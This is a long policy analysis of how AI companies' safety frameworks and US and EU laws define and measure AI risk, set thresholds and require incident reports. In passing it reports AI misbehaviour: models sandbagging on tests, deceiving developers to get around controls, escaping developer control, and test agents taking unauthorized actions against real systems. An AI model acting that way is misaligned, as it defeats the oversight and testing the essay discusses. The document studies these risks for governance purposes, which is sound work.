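His defenders' best example is lead in gasoline. Lead made engines run better, but it got into children's blood and damaged their brains. In March 1985 the EPA cut the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.1. It still allowed some lead because engines built for leaded fuel needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams per gallon to avoid damage, according to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986).

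*Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), an analysis by EPA's economists, estimated that refiners would have to spend more to make gasoline, but fewer children would need medical treatment or extra help at school, and cars would last longer and pollute less. According to EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985), the agency also adopted the rule because drivers were putting leaded gasoline in cars built for unleaded, which ruined the cars' pollution controls. Some benefits were still uncertain. When EPA announced the limit, it was asking for comments on new evidence that lead raised adults' blood pressure.

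A later EPA review of 15 such analyses found that the recommendation for much stricter lead limits produced the largest gain, $6.7 billion in net benefits. The review concluded that economic analysis led to stricter rules as often as to weaker ones. The agency was judging its own work and counting predicted benefits. Still, the lead analysis is evidence against the idea that quantifying costs and benefits always helps industry.

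Opponents of cost-benefit analysis say that this story starts too late. The Center for Progressive Regulation points out that companies had added lead to gasoline since the 1920s despite clear health warnings, and that the EPA first restricted it in the 1970s under the Clean Air Act. By its account, cost-benefit analysis played only "a supporting role in the final act." Frank Ackerman, Lisa Heinzerling and Rachel Massey go further and argue that the method would have given the wrong answer in the early 1970s, when researchers had much less data on what lead did to children. Carlin, an economist at the EPA, disputes their conclusion in *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), noting that they chose to examine decisions they believed everyone would now consider good.

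By 1985 the economists could draw on surveys showing that lead levels in Americans' blood had fallen in the late 1970s as the amount of lead sold in gasoline fell. The earlier restrictions had helped produce some of the data that justified a much stricter one.

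## How companies came to define AI risk by what can be tested, 2016 to 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, removed persuasion from the list of dangers that could delay the release of a new AI model. It now required every danger on the list to be measurable, severe and new, among other things. Earlier statements about AI had covered much more, including fairness, privacy and human rights, but most of them gave outsiders no way to check whether a company was keeping its commitments.

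### Principles without tests

The Partnership on AI, a group founded by large technology companies, published one of the first sets of AI principles in 2016. By April 2020 the German organization AlgorithmWatch had counted more than 160 sets from governments, companies and other groups. Researchers at Harvard compared 35 of the most significant and found eight recurring themes, including privacy, accountability and human control of technology. But a company could promise fairness without saying what would make a system unfair.

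Ryan Budish noticed that about a third of these documents called for managing AI's "risk." *AI's Risky Business* (Budish 2021) found that none adequately explained how to define or measure a risk when so much was uncertain. One declaration on human rights used the word "risk" 28 times in 16 pages.

Budish warned that "risk" had two meanings. In the numerical sense, experts calculate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and politicians then decide what to do about it. The National Research Council had recommended roughly this division of labor in 1983. In the deliberative sense, the people a technology might affect help decide what counts as a risk, and officials also consider evidence they can't quantify.

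A trade dispute over beef shows the difference. The European Union had banned beef from cattle treated with certain growth hormones, and the United States challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, whose rules required a risk assessment. In 1997 a panel decided that the assessment had to be a scientific examination, free of value judgments, and ruled against the ban. An appeals body also ruled against the ban, but it disagreed with the panel's reasoning and held that an assessment could include things no laboratory can measure, because it had to address "risk in human societies as they actually exist."

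Budish preferred the deliberative meaning for AI, because a system that works well in one country may harm people in another, and it may change before anyone has finished measuring it. But Budish expected strong pressure to use numbers, because programmers can't write code for a vague idea of fairness and lawmakers want rules that programmers can follow. Deliberation is also slow, and people with different interests often disagree.

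Budish was right about the tendency to favor numbers. The article also suggested that AI's greatest risks were human ones, such as injustice, rather than chemical or biological ones. Within three years, several leading companies were testing mainly whether their models could help with weapons and cyberattacks.

### Kaminski's case against risk regulation

Lawmakers were also starting to describe AI's harms as risks. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski compared five laws, bills and voluntary standards from Europe and the United States. She argued that treating AI's harms as risks shapes the outcome before anyone measures anything.

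Risk regulation usually assumes that people will use the technology. If a city wanted software to predict which parents will neglect their children, a risk assessment would look for errors in the predictions and ways to reduce them. It would be less likely to lead officials to reject such predictions altogether. Kaminski acknowledges that risk regulation can also start from a ban. American regulators keep a new medicine off the market until they consider it safe enough, and a bill in Washington State would have banned some government uses of AI. But most of the AI rules she studied made little use of bans, and none required a true license.

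Risk regulation also favors harms that someone can count. Investigators can count the identity thefts that follow a data leak, but they can't easily count the loss of dignity people feel when software watches them. Risk assessments also usually cover whole populations, so their averages can hide a serious harm to a small group. Under the EU's draft AI law, outside inspectors would check AI that could endanger physical safety, while companies would mostly check for themselves whether their systems threatened fundamental rights.

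Kaminski's third objection builds on Wagner's work on the "science charade," in which agencies present policy choices as science. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and an employer's software selects 30 of the men and 20 of the women because more of the men have done similar work. An engineer who compares men and women with the same experience finds no difference, while one who compares overall selection rates finds a large gap. Lawyers have long disagreed about which comparison shows discrimination. But if the company reports only that its software passed a fairness test, nobody outside the company will know that an engineer chose between them. The EU draft left many choices like this to private standards bodies.

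Finally, risk regulation seldom compensates anyone. A woman rejected for a job by faulty software might get nothing, even if a regulator later made the company fix the software. Regulators also learn from lawsuits about harms they had not expected, but Kaminski thought courts would hear few cases about AI because the harm is often hard to trace or prove.

Kaminski thinks risk regulation may in many ways be a "good-enough fit" for AI, and she does not want to abandon it. Her second and third objections are the stronger ones. Whether rules assume that people will use a technology depends on how they are written, and the companies building the most capable models soon promised to stop in some circumstances.

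### The turn to severe risks

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. The declaration mentioned bias and privacy but concentrated on the catastrophic harm that the most capable ("frontier") models might cause, especially through cyberattacks and biotechnology.

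Companies were already writing frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* called for "proactive, science-based determinations" of when it was safe to continue. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

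This promise went further than most of the rules Kaminski had studied, and it helps explain why the frameworks became narrower. A company that promises to stop at a certain point has to be able to tell when it has reached that point. It can test whether a model helps people grow a dangerous virus, but it would find it much harder to say when a model had done intolerable damage to public trust.

Governments narrowed their work for a different reason. Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable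 risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Britain left out bias because the government had decided it was not the institute's job. In the terms used for the bakery merger, this was a limit of definition. Difficulty of measurement can't explain the omission, because anyone with the records can compare how often a hiring system selects men and women, and researchers have published many tests for bias in language models.

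### The criteria for inclusion

Meta published its framework in February 2025. The framework covered a risk only if it was plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about without advanced AI, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta considered a risk plausible if it could describe how the harm would happen and define a threat scenario that it could simulate. For example, it could ask one team to break into a practice network with the model's help and another team to try without it, but a company can't simulate twenty years of falling wages this way.

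Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adopted five criteria, which drew partly on Meta's. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | A harm that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify how advanced AI would lead to severe harm | A danger that nobody has thought of yet |
| Measurable | Tests of a model can closely track the potential for the harm | A gradual loss of trust in the news |
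| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A fraud that costs its victims $1 billion |
| Net new | People could not cause the harm on the same scale, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021 | A scam that criminals could already run just as cheaply |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or nobody can feasibly repair it | A slow fall in wages that a government could reverse |

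A risk must meet all five criteria to become what OpenAI calls a tracked category. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "high" threshold, at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards, and a "critical" threshold, at which it promises to halt development until it has specified adequate ones.

For biological weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's high threshold if it gives "meaningful" help to someone with only basic training who is trying to make a known biological threat. OpenAI compares this with what the person could have done with the tools available in 2021. It runs automated tests on five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release, including questions about how to fix problems in the laboratory. If the scores pass a level OpenAI set in advance, an internal group of senior staff reviews them. The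 group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. The company's leaders make the final decision.

Kaminski's third objection applies here. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Scientists might be able to estimate those figures, but whether the increase is "meaningful" depends on how much danger people are willing to accept, and OpenAI's staff make that judgment. The 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticizes the framework for barely discussing the tests themselves.

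The requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable is reasonable when a company is deciding whether to release a model. The company can't undo the release of a virus, but it can correct a gradual harm later by changing its product, provided someone is watching for that harm. It may also be unclear at first whether a harm can be repaired. British officials in 1906 could not have known whether the damage from asbestos was permanent, because nobody had examined enough workers.

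OpenAI has a second list, of research categories, for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all the criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list in 2025. Nuclear weapons are clearly severe enough, but OpenAI said that it could not fully study the danger without classified information and that anyone building a bomb would need material that is very hard to get. It still trains its models to refuse requests for help with these weapons. Another research category is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. If models learned to do this reliably, the scores for every other category would be much less useful.

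OpenAI promises to develop better ways of measuring the risks on its research list, so a risk that does not qualify today might qualify later. This partly addresses the problem OSHA and the FTC faced when they had too little evidence to act. OpenAI left persuasion off this list too.

### OpenAI and Google disagree about persuasion

Persuasion had been one of four risk categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework, and the company had found ways to test it. In 2024 it compared arguments written by its o1 model with arguments people had posted on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. It rated the model's persuasion risk as medium. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI would not release a model whose risk was still rated high with safeguards in place.

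OpenAI gave several reasons for removing the persuasion category. It already banned the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and it investigated attempts to use them for propaganda. It thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for labeling where an image came from. It also said that persuasion did not fit the new criteria, citing its definition of severe harm.

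Suppose a chatbot changes the votes of 1 percent of its 50 million users. Those 500,000 votes could decide a close election. Researchers could measure the effect with an experiment in which some voters talk to the chatbot and others don't. The harm might also be irremediable, since a country can't easily hold the election again. But a changed election result is not itself a death or a financial loss, so it would be hard to count as severe under OpenAI's definition. It might also fail the "net new" criterion, because campaigns had ways to change votes long before 2021. So the requirement that a harm be measurable was probably not the main obstacle to counting this one.

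Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behavior substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The two companies had access to much the same research, so the evidence alone did not determine either choice.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026, in a second framework published to show how the company met legal requirements in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as a systemic risk. But it has no levels for this risk, although it has three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. OpenAI says its approach is still "exploratory," and that watching for manipulation after release may be better than testing for it beforehand.

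There is a good argument for monitoring for propaganda campaigns after a model is released. A campaign depends on fake accounts, a platform and an audience, none of which are part of the model. Someone who tests only the model could miss a campaign that an investigator would later find in the company's records. But monitoring after release can't delay the release. OpenAI also describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory, so it has written down levels for a risk before the science was mature.

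### Thresholds under pressure in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a new model, Astra, had reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model at that threshold can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding on September 1, making Astra the first model the company had placed at the critical level.

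OpenAI had already paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also isolated Astra more strictly from the internet. The company estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It took these expensive steps partly because of the threshold and partly because of a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models.

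The framework had required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under the new controls while other work stayed paused, so it is debatable whether the company fully kept this promise. But outsiders can at least compare what OpenAI did with what it had written, which they could not have done with a promise to develop AI responsibly.

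The 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* is still the latest. OpenAI (2026) described it in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was saying it needed a broader approach and would revise the document.

Anthropic changed its framework more. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, says the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw little sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead."

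Anthropic's framework already treated cyberattacks less strictly than OpenAI's did. Its 2024 and 2025 versions listed the ability to carry them out as something to investigate, but set no threshold that would automatically require more safeguards. OpenAI had set such a threshold and was testing for it, so the difference between the two companies again came from a choice about what to include.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force in December 2026 took effect on July 8 and was the fifth that year. It relies heavily on risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough, and provides for outside experts to review the reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research, but much of it is a written argument about misalignment, in which a model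 pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report breaks this argument into separate claims, rates some dangers "very unlikely" and others only "somewhat unlikely," and includes a review by Claude.

This is a partial move away from defining risk by test scores. A written argument can cover dangers that no single test detects, and it lets reviewers challenge the assumptions behind each claim. It is closer to Budish's deliberative meaning of risk, although the participants are mostly experts the company employs or invites. It is also harder to enforce, because two honest reviewers who agree that a model scored 70 percent on a test can still disagree about whether a disaster is "somewhat unlikely."

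### The case for testable commitments

The main argument for the criteria is that nobody can enforce a commitment they can't test. Suppose one company promises that its models will respect human dignity. Another promises not to release a model that lets beginners complete more than half the steps in making a dangerous virus, unless the model has safeguards that outside experts have failed to break. If both companies break their promises, only the second is likely to be caught. Bork had made a similar argument for giving judges a single aim.

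The criteria also help a company set priorities. Each test takes skilled people and time, and a company that tested for forty dangers could have too little left for the few that might kill thousands of people. OpenAI says it set a high bar for this reason and deals with less severe harms through its other safety work. The "net new" criterion keeps a company from spending effort on dangers that would be just as great without AI.

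These arguments justify having a short list of testable commitments, but they do not show that everything left off the list is handled well. OpenAI's policies on political persuasion may work well, but the company has not named a persuasion result that would make it hold back a model. The choice of criteria is also hard to test, because no experiment could have settled whether OpenAI should define severe harm by deaths and financial losses, or whether it should leave out election outcomes.

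A test also can't make a company keep a promise it is free to withdraw. Anthropic's pledge to pause was among the clearest in any framework, and the company dropped it when it thought its competitors would not pause too. Outsiders could see the change but couldn't prevent it. By then lawmakers had begun to turn parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. GovAI notes that the frameworks were a foundation for new AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

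## What AI laws count as harm, 2024 to 2026

In September 2025 California became the first US state to require frontier safety frameworks by law. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. New York and Illinois copied that definition in 2026. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers many smaller harms, but companies may struggle to tell when some of them have happened.

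### California's definition of a catastrophe

SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if the potential loss is large, the risk is foreseeable, and a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm in one of three ways, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user.

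Suppose a gang uses a model to shut down a hospital network, causing $3 billion in damage. The attack would fit the definition if the model ran it alone, but might not if gang members directed every step, because humans would then have overseen it. A court could read "oversight" differently, but the wording suggests that lawmakers were thinking mainly of AI that acts alone.

The words "single incident" matter even more. If unsupervised AI agents stole $50 million from each of forty banks over a year, the banks would lose $2 billion, twice the legal threshold, but each theft would reach only 5 percent of it. One theft of $1.1 billion would exceed the threshold, although the total loss would be much smaller.

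A prosecutor might argue that the forty thefts were one incident, especially if they all exploited the same flaw. SB 53 doesn't define "incident." *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many.

A high threshold is reasonable because reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which could miss a real emergency among thousands of reports of ordinary fraud. The threshold is also far lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But neither point explains why the law counts each incident separately. Lawmakers could have kept the $1 billion figure and applied it to the total from related incidents in a year.

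The definition also affects duties other than incident reporting. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A company can meet these duties without assessing harms that build up gradually.

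From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The department does not have to consider whether the definition of catastrophic risk leaves anything out, though the legislature can change that definition at any time.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different trigger for reporting. A company would have had to report an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm," according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The reportable events included the theft or release of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a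 copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Lawmakers then replaced these provisions with California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) broadened one part of the definition of a catastrophe by requiring more than 50 victims instead of 100. But the theft of a model's weights now counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied a model but had not yet used it, the original law could have required a report, while the amended one probably wouldn't.

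New York did keep a shorter deadline, giving companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and New York's 72-hour deadline. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the act is the first state law to require independent safety audits. From 2028, outside auditors will check each year whether large developers have complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure. An auditor could catch a company that ignored its own framework, but would have no reason to object if the framework left out a harm that the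 law doesn't cover. However, New York and Illinois officials will be able to recommend changes to any part of their laws in yearly reports that begin in 2028 and 2029.

Congress had not passed a comparable law by December 4, 2026, but it had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

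The FRONTIER Act, first introduced in July, is the least prescriptive. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version as a set of national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The MONITOR Act would go further and require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

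Licensing would let officials act before anyone was hurt, but they would still have to choose which dangers to test for. Liability would leave more of that choice to people who sue, since they could bring claims over harms officials had not thought of.

Advocacy groups have also concentrated on catastrophic risk. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others wrote to Senate leaders with minimum demands for a federal law, including binding safety standards and independent evaluations of advanced AI. They listed safety rules for children's use of chatbots among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention." Some of these groups work mainly on consumer protection or children's media, so these priorities probably reflect what they thought a bill on frontier AI should do, not indifference to children.

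### Europe's lists of harms

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk partly by their use, such as choosing job applicants, grading students, deciding who gets credit or helping the police. A small program that ranks job applications can be high-risk even if it could never help anyone build a weapon. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so discrimination counts as a harm.

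The act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk." A code of practice explains how developers can follow the rules. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists the code's four main areas of risk: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation is the main addition to the American list. A manipulation campaign that changed an election result could fall within the European code, but it would not count as a catastrophe in California unless it also caused deaths, injuries or property losses through one of the listed acts.

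Europe also sets a much lower bar for reporting an incident. The table compares the triggers.

| | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | More than 50 victims of one catastrophe; any bodily injury from stolen weights or loss of control | One death, or serious harm to one person's health |
| Property | More than $1 billion in a single incident | "Serious harm," with no fixed amount |
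| Fundamental rights | No trigger | A breach of EU law that protects them |
| Critical infrastructure | No separate trigger | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Usual deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

This broader definition makes harm harder to measure. A company can usually tell whether someone has died. But Gomez and colleagues point out that before it can report a breach of fundamental rights, it has to identify every relevant legal duty, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. The developer of a chatbot may not know that an employer is using it to reject job applicants.

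European banking rules set reporting thresholds that are as definite as California's but low enough to include moderate harms. A bank may have to report a computer failure if it affects more than 10 percent of its users, 100,000 clients or two EU countries, among other criteria. AI regulators could use similar thresholds for data leaks or outages, but not for discrimination, because a company has to recognize discrimination before it can count the victims.

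### Computing power and systemic risk

The American state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. California counts later training toward its threshold, so its law would apply to a model built with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and improved with another 3 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

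A threshold like this has some of the advantages of the 30 percent presumption in merger law. A company can calculate how much computing power it will use before it starts training, and under SB 53, officials are to favor definitions that companies can apply early and outsiders can verify. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations as training methods improve. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that another law might then be needed.

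Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) raise a more basic objection in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. The EU act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, but in finance, where regulators have used the idea for decades, it usually comes from the connections between institutions. A bank failure becomes a crisis when other banks have lent it money, even if no single bank is unusually powerful.

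Suppose ten banks use small credit-scoring models trained on similar data, and all ten models score the same group of borrowers too low. A borrower wrongly rejected by one bank could usually try another, but here none of the ten would lend to them. The models are far below the 10²⁵ training operations above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would apply to each model, but an official who checked them separately could miss their combined effect.

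Hacker and colleagues name discrimination at scale, widespread false answers and interactions between AI agents as systemic risks that the current laws do not address. They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights, elections, children and public well-being. But other scholars they cite criticize the act for never defining systemic risk, which leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms.

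The objection is convincing for discrimination, because a model's size is a poor guide to how many people it treats unfairly. It is weaker for biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, where the most capable models may create dangers that smaller ones don't. A law could use computing power as the measure for those risks and the number of people affected for harms like discrimination.

### Reports that wait for harm

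Most incident triggers in these laws apply only after harm has happened, as Gomez and colleagues found when they compared the AI Act with SB 53. The clearest exception in the American laws requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. In Europe, a breach of fundamental rights can also count as an incident before it causes any further injury.

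An AI developer can often detect a danger long before it learns of any harm, so waiting for harm makes less sense for AI than for many other products. If a model gives someone working instructions for a nerve agent, the developer has the conversation in its records but may never learn what the person did next. The World Health Organization's rules address a similar problem with smallpox by requiring countries to report even a single case, because waiting for an epidemic would leave too little time to stop it.

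In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two leading developers voluntarily published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten rounds of testing. Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report such an event unless it injured someone, led to a catastrophe or met the narrow conditions of the deception clause.

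The problem extends beyond California. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading AI developer of their own. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Prohibitions covered what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm," as they put it. Outside the EU, none legally required developers to evaluate their models.

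Gomez and colleagues tried to design better rules and tested them on ten incidents, some real and some partly constructed. The rules required immediate attention to a few events, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt. The rules also grouped incidents with a common cause, which mattered for the intimate images that people made with the chatbot Grok without the subjects' consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of these images an hour. Someone who assessed each image separately would have rated the harm as moderate at most, even though the combined harm was severe.

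The rules worked less well for psychological harm from chatbots. Gomez and colleagues could group the cases, but their severity scale had no suitable description of distress or emotional dependence. Nobody could tell from a single conversation whether the person would have become ill anyway. The study covered only ten incidents, chosen to represent different kinds of risk, so it can't show how often real reporting systems miss something.

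### Expected harm as a common unit

One way to include small but frequent harms is to add them up before they happen. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose this partly because companies' thresholds are so hard to compare. For people's misuse of AI, they would translate the thresholds into expected harm:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

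Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 cyberattacks a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $5 million. Expected harm is $100 million a year. A new AI model makes attacks easier, so criminals attempt 1,500 and 3 percent succeed. Expected harm rises to $225 million. Under the proposal, the harm attributable to the model would be the difference, $125 million a year.

Under this formula, increasing either the number of attempts or the success rate alone would add $50 million in expected harm, for a total of $150 million. Making both changes would add $125 million rather than $100 million, because the 500 extra attempts would also succeed at the higher rate.

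An attack usually has several stages, and an attacker has to succeed at all of them. If an attacker has a 40 percent chance of breaking into a network, a 25 percent chance of then spreading through it, and a 20 percent chance of then locking the files, the whole attack succeeds 2 percent of the time. A model that raises only the last figure to 30 percent raises the overall rate to 3 percent. Testers can therefore look for the stage at which a model helps most.

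The added harm also depends on how a company releases a model. If the company gave only vetted customers access and this prevented 60 percent of the added harm, the $125 million would fall to $50 million. If it published the weights, the figure could rise above $125 million, because users could remove the safeguards.

This method would count the forty bank thefts as $2 billion of harm in a year. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 counts losses per incident rather than per year, so regulators can't simply apply the law's $1 billion figure to expected harm.

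The result of the calculation depends on uncertain inputs. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased that cost by 1 percent would add about $5 billion a year, with a range of $1 billion to $10 billion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion, and 1 percent of that is $166 million. Anterola and colleagues describe their figures for attack numbers and success rates as illustrations, and they do not propose using the result alone to decide whether a company may release a model.

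For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number. If there were two attempts a year, each of which would kill a million people if it succeeded, the expected harm would be 200 deaths a year with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and 20,000 with a 1 in 100 chance. There have been too few attempts to choose confidently between such figures. Researchers can still use the exercise to decide which evidence to collect, but if a law required a reliable estimate before officials could act, they would face the same difficulty that OSHA had with benzene.

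Anterola and colleagues did not use expected harm for AI that automates AI research, because such AI could worsen several dangers, including loss of control and the concentration of power, rather than lead to one particular kind of damage. They would instead measure the usual pace of AI progress and look for a model that clearly breaks the trend. This would work like a structural presumption in merger law.

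### Harms without attempts

The formula fits crimes and attacks because someone tries to do something and either succeeds or fails, but many other harms come from ordinary use. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Harm | What could count as an attempt | What the formula would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | Each message to a possible victim | Mainly the victims' distress |
| Biased hiring software | Each job application | The loss of dignity, and people who stop applying |
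| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Nothing, because nobody is attacking the user | Nearly all of it |
| Loss of trust in the news | Each fake report, but not the doubt it casts on true ones | Most of it |
| Lower wages as AI takes over tasks | Nothing, because employers are making ordinary business decisions | Nearly all of it |

Gomez and colleagues call some of these harms "standing conditions," meaning that they continue at a low level across a large population and have no clear beginning or end. Incident reports don't suit these harms, because officials would receive either constant reports or none, depending on whether each case triggered one.

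Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for unusual changes instead, as banks do to detect fraud. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 users of a chatbot normally show signs of severe emotional dependence, and the figure rises to 8 after an update. The company would have to report the increase even though it could not prove the chatbot had harmed any particular person. Companies would first have to agree on a definition of dependence, because they now use different ones.

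Monitoring a chatbot for increases in harm has a weakness similar to the cellophane fallacy in antitrust. If the chatbot was already harming many people when monitoring began, officials would treat that level of harm as normal and notice only increases. They would need other evidence to judge the starting level, such as a comparison with people who don't use the chatbot.

### Which risks US documents discuss

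*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI, dating from January 2020 to January 20, 2026, and recorded which of 24 kinds of risk each one discussed. The documents gave more attention to security, reliability and failures of governance than to most social, economic and environmental risks. They rarely discussed environmental damage, the declining value of human work or interactions between AI agents.

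For almost every kind of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described specific measures in any detail. Experts rated finance and health care as highly vulnerable to AI risks, but the documents covered them less than government and national security.

These results fit the idea that officials neglect diffuse harms, but they do not prove it. The collection includes proposals that never became law, so it measures what officials and legislators wrote about more than what companies must do. It also leaves out most laws that are not specific to AI, and finance and health care already have many of those. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents after being compared with human reviewers on only six of them. Hung and colleagues warn that a lack of AI-specific documents does not show that a risk is poorly governed.

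### What other laws cover

A harm that SB 53 omits may still be illegal under another law. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150. Nearly every state bans intimate deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and a federal law requires platforms to remove such images when someone notifies them. Neither rule has SB 53's threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

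Privacy law covers some of the data that AI companies collect and reveal. California clarified that its consumer privacy law applies to personal information in an AI system's output. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from billions of online photos, settled claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law and other state laws for $50 million. But these protections differ by state, and the United States has no general federal privacy law.

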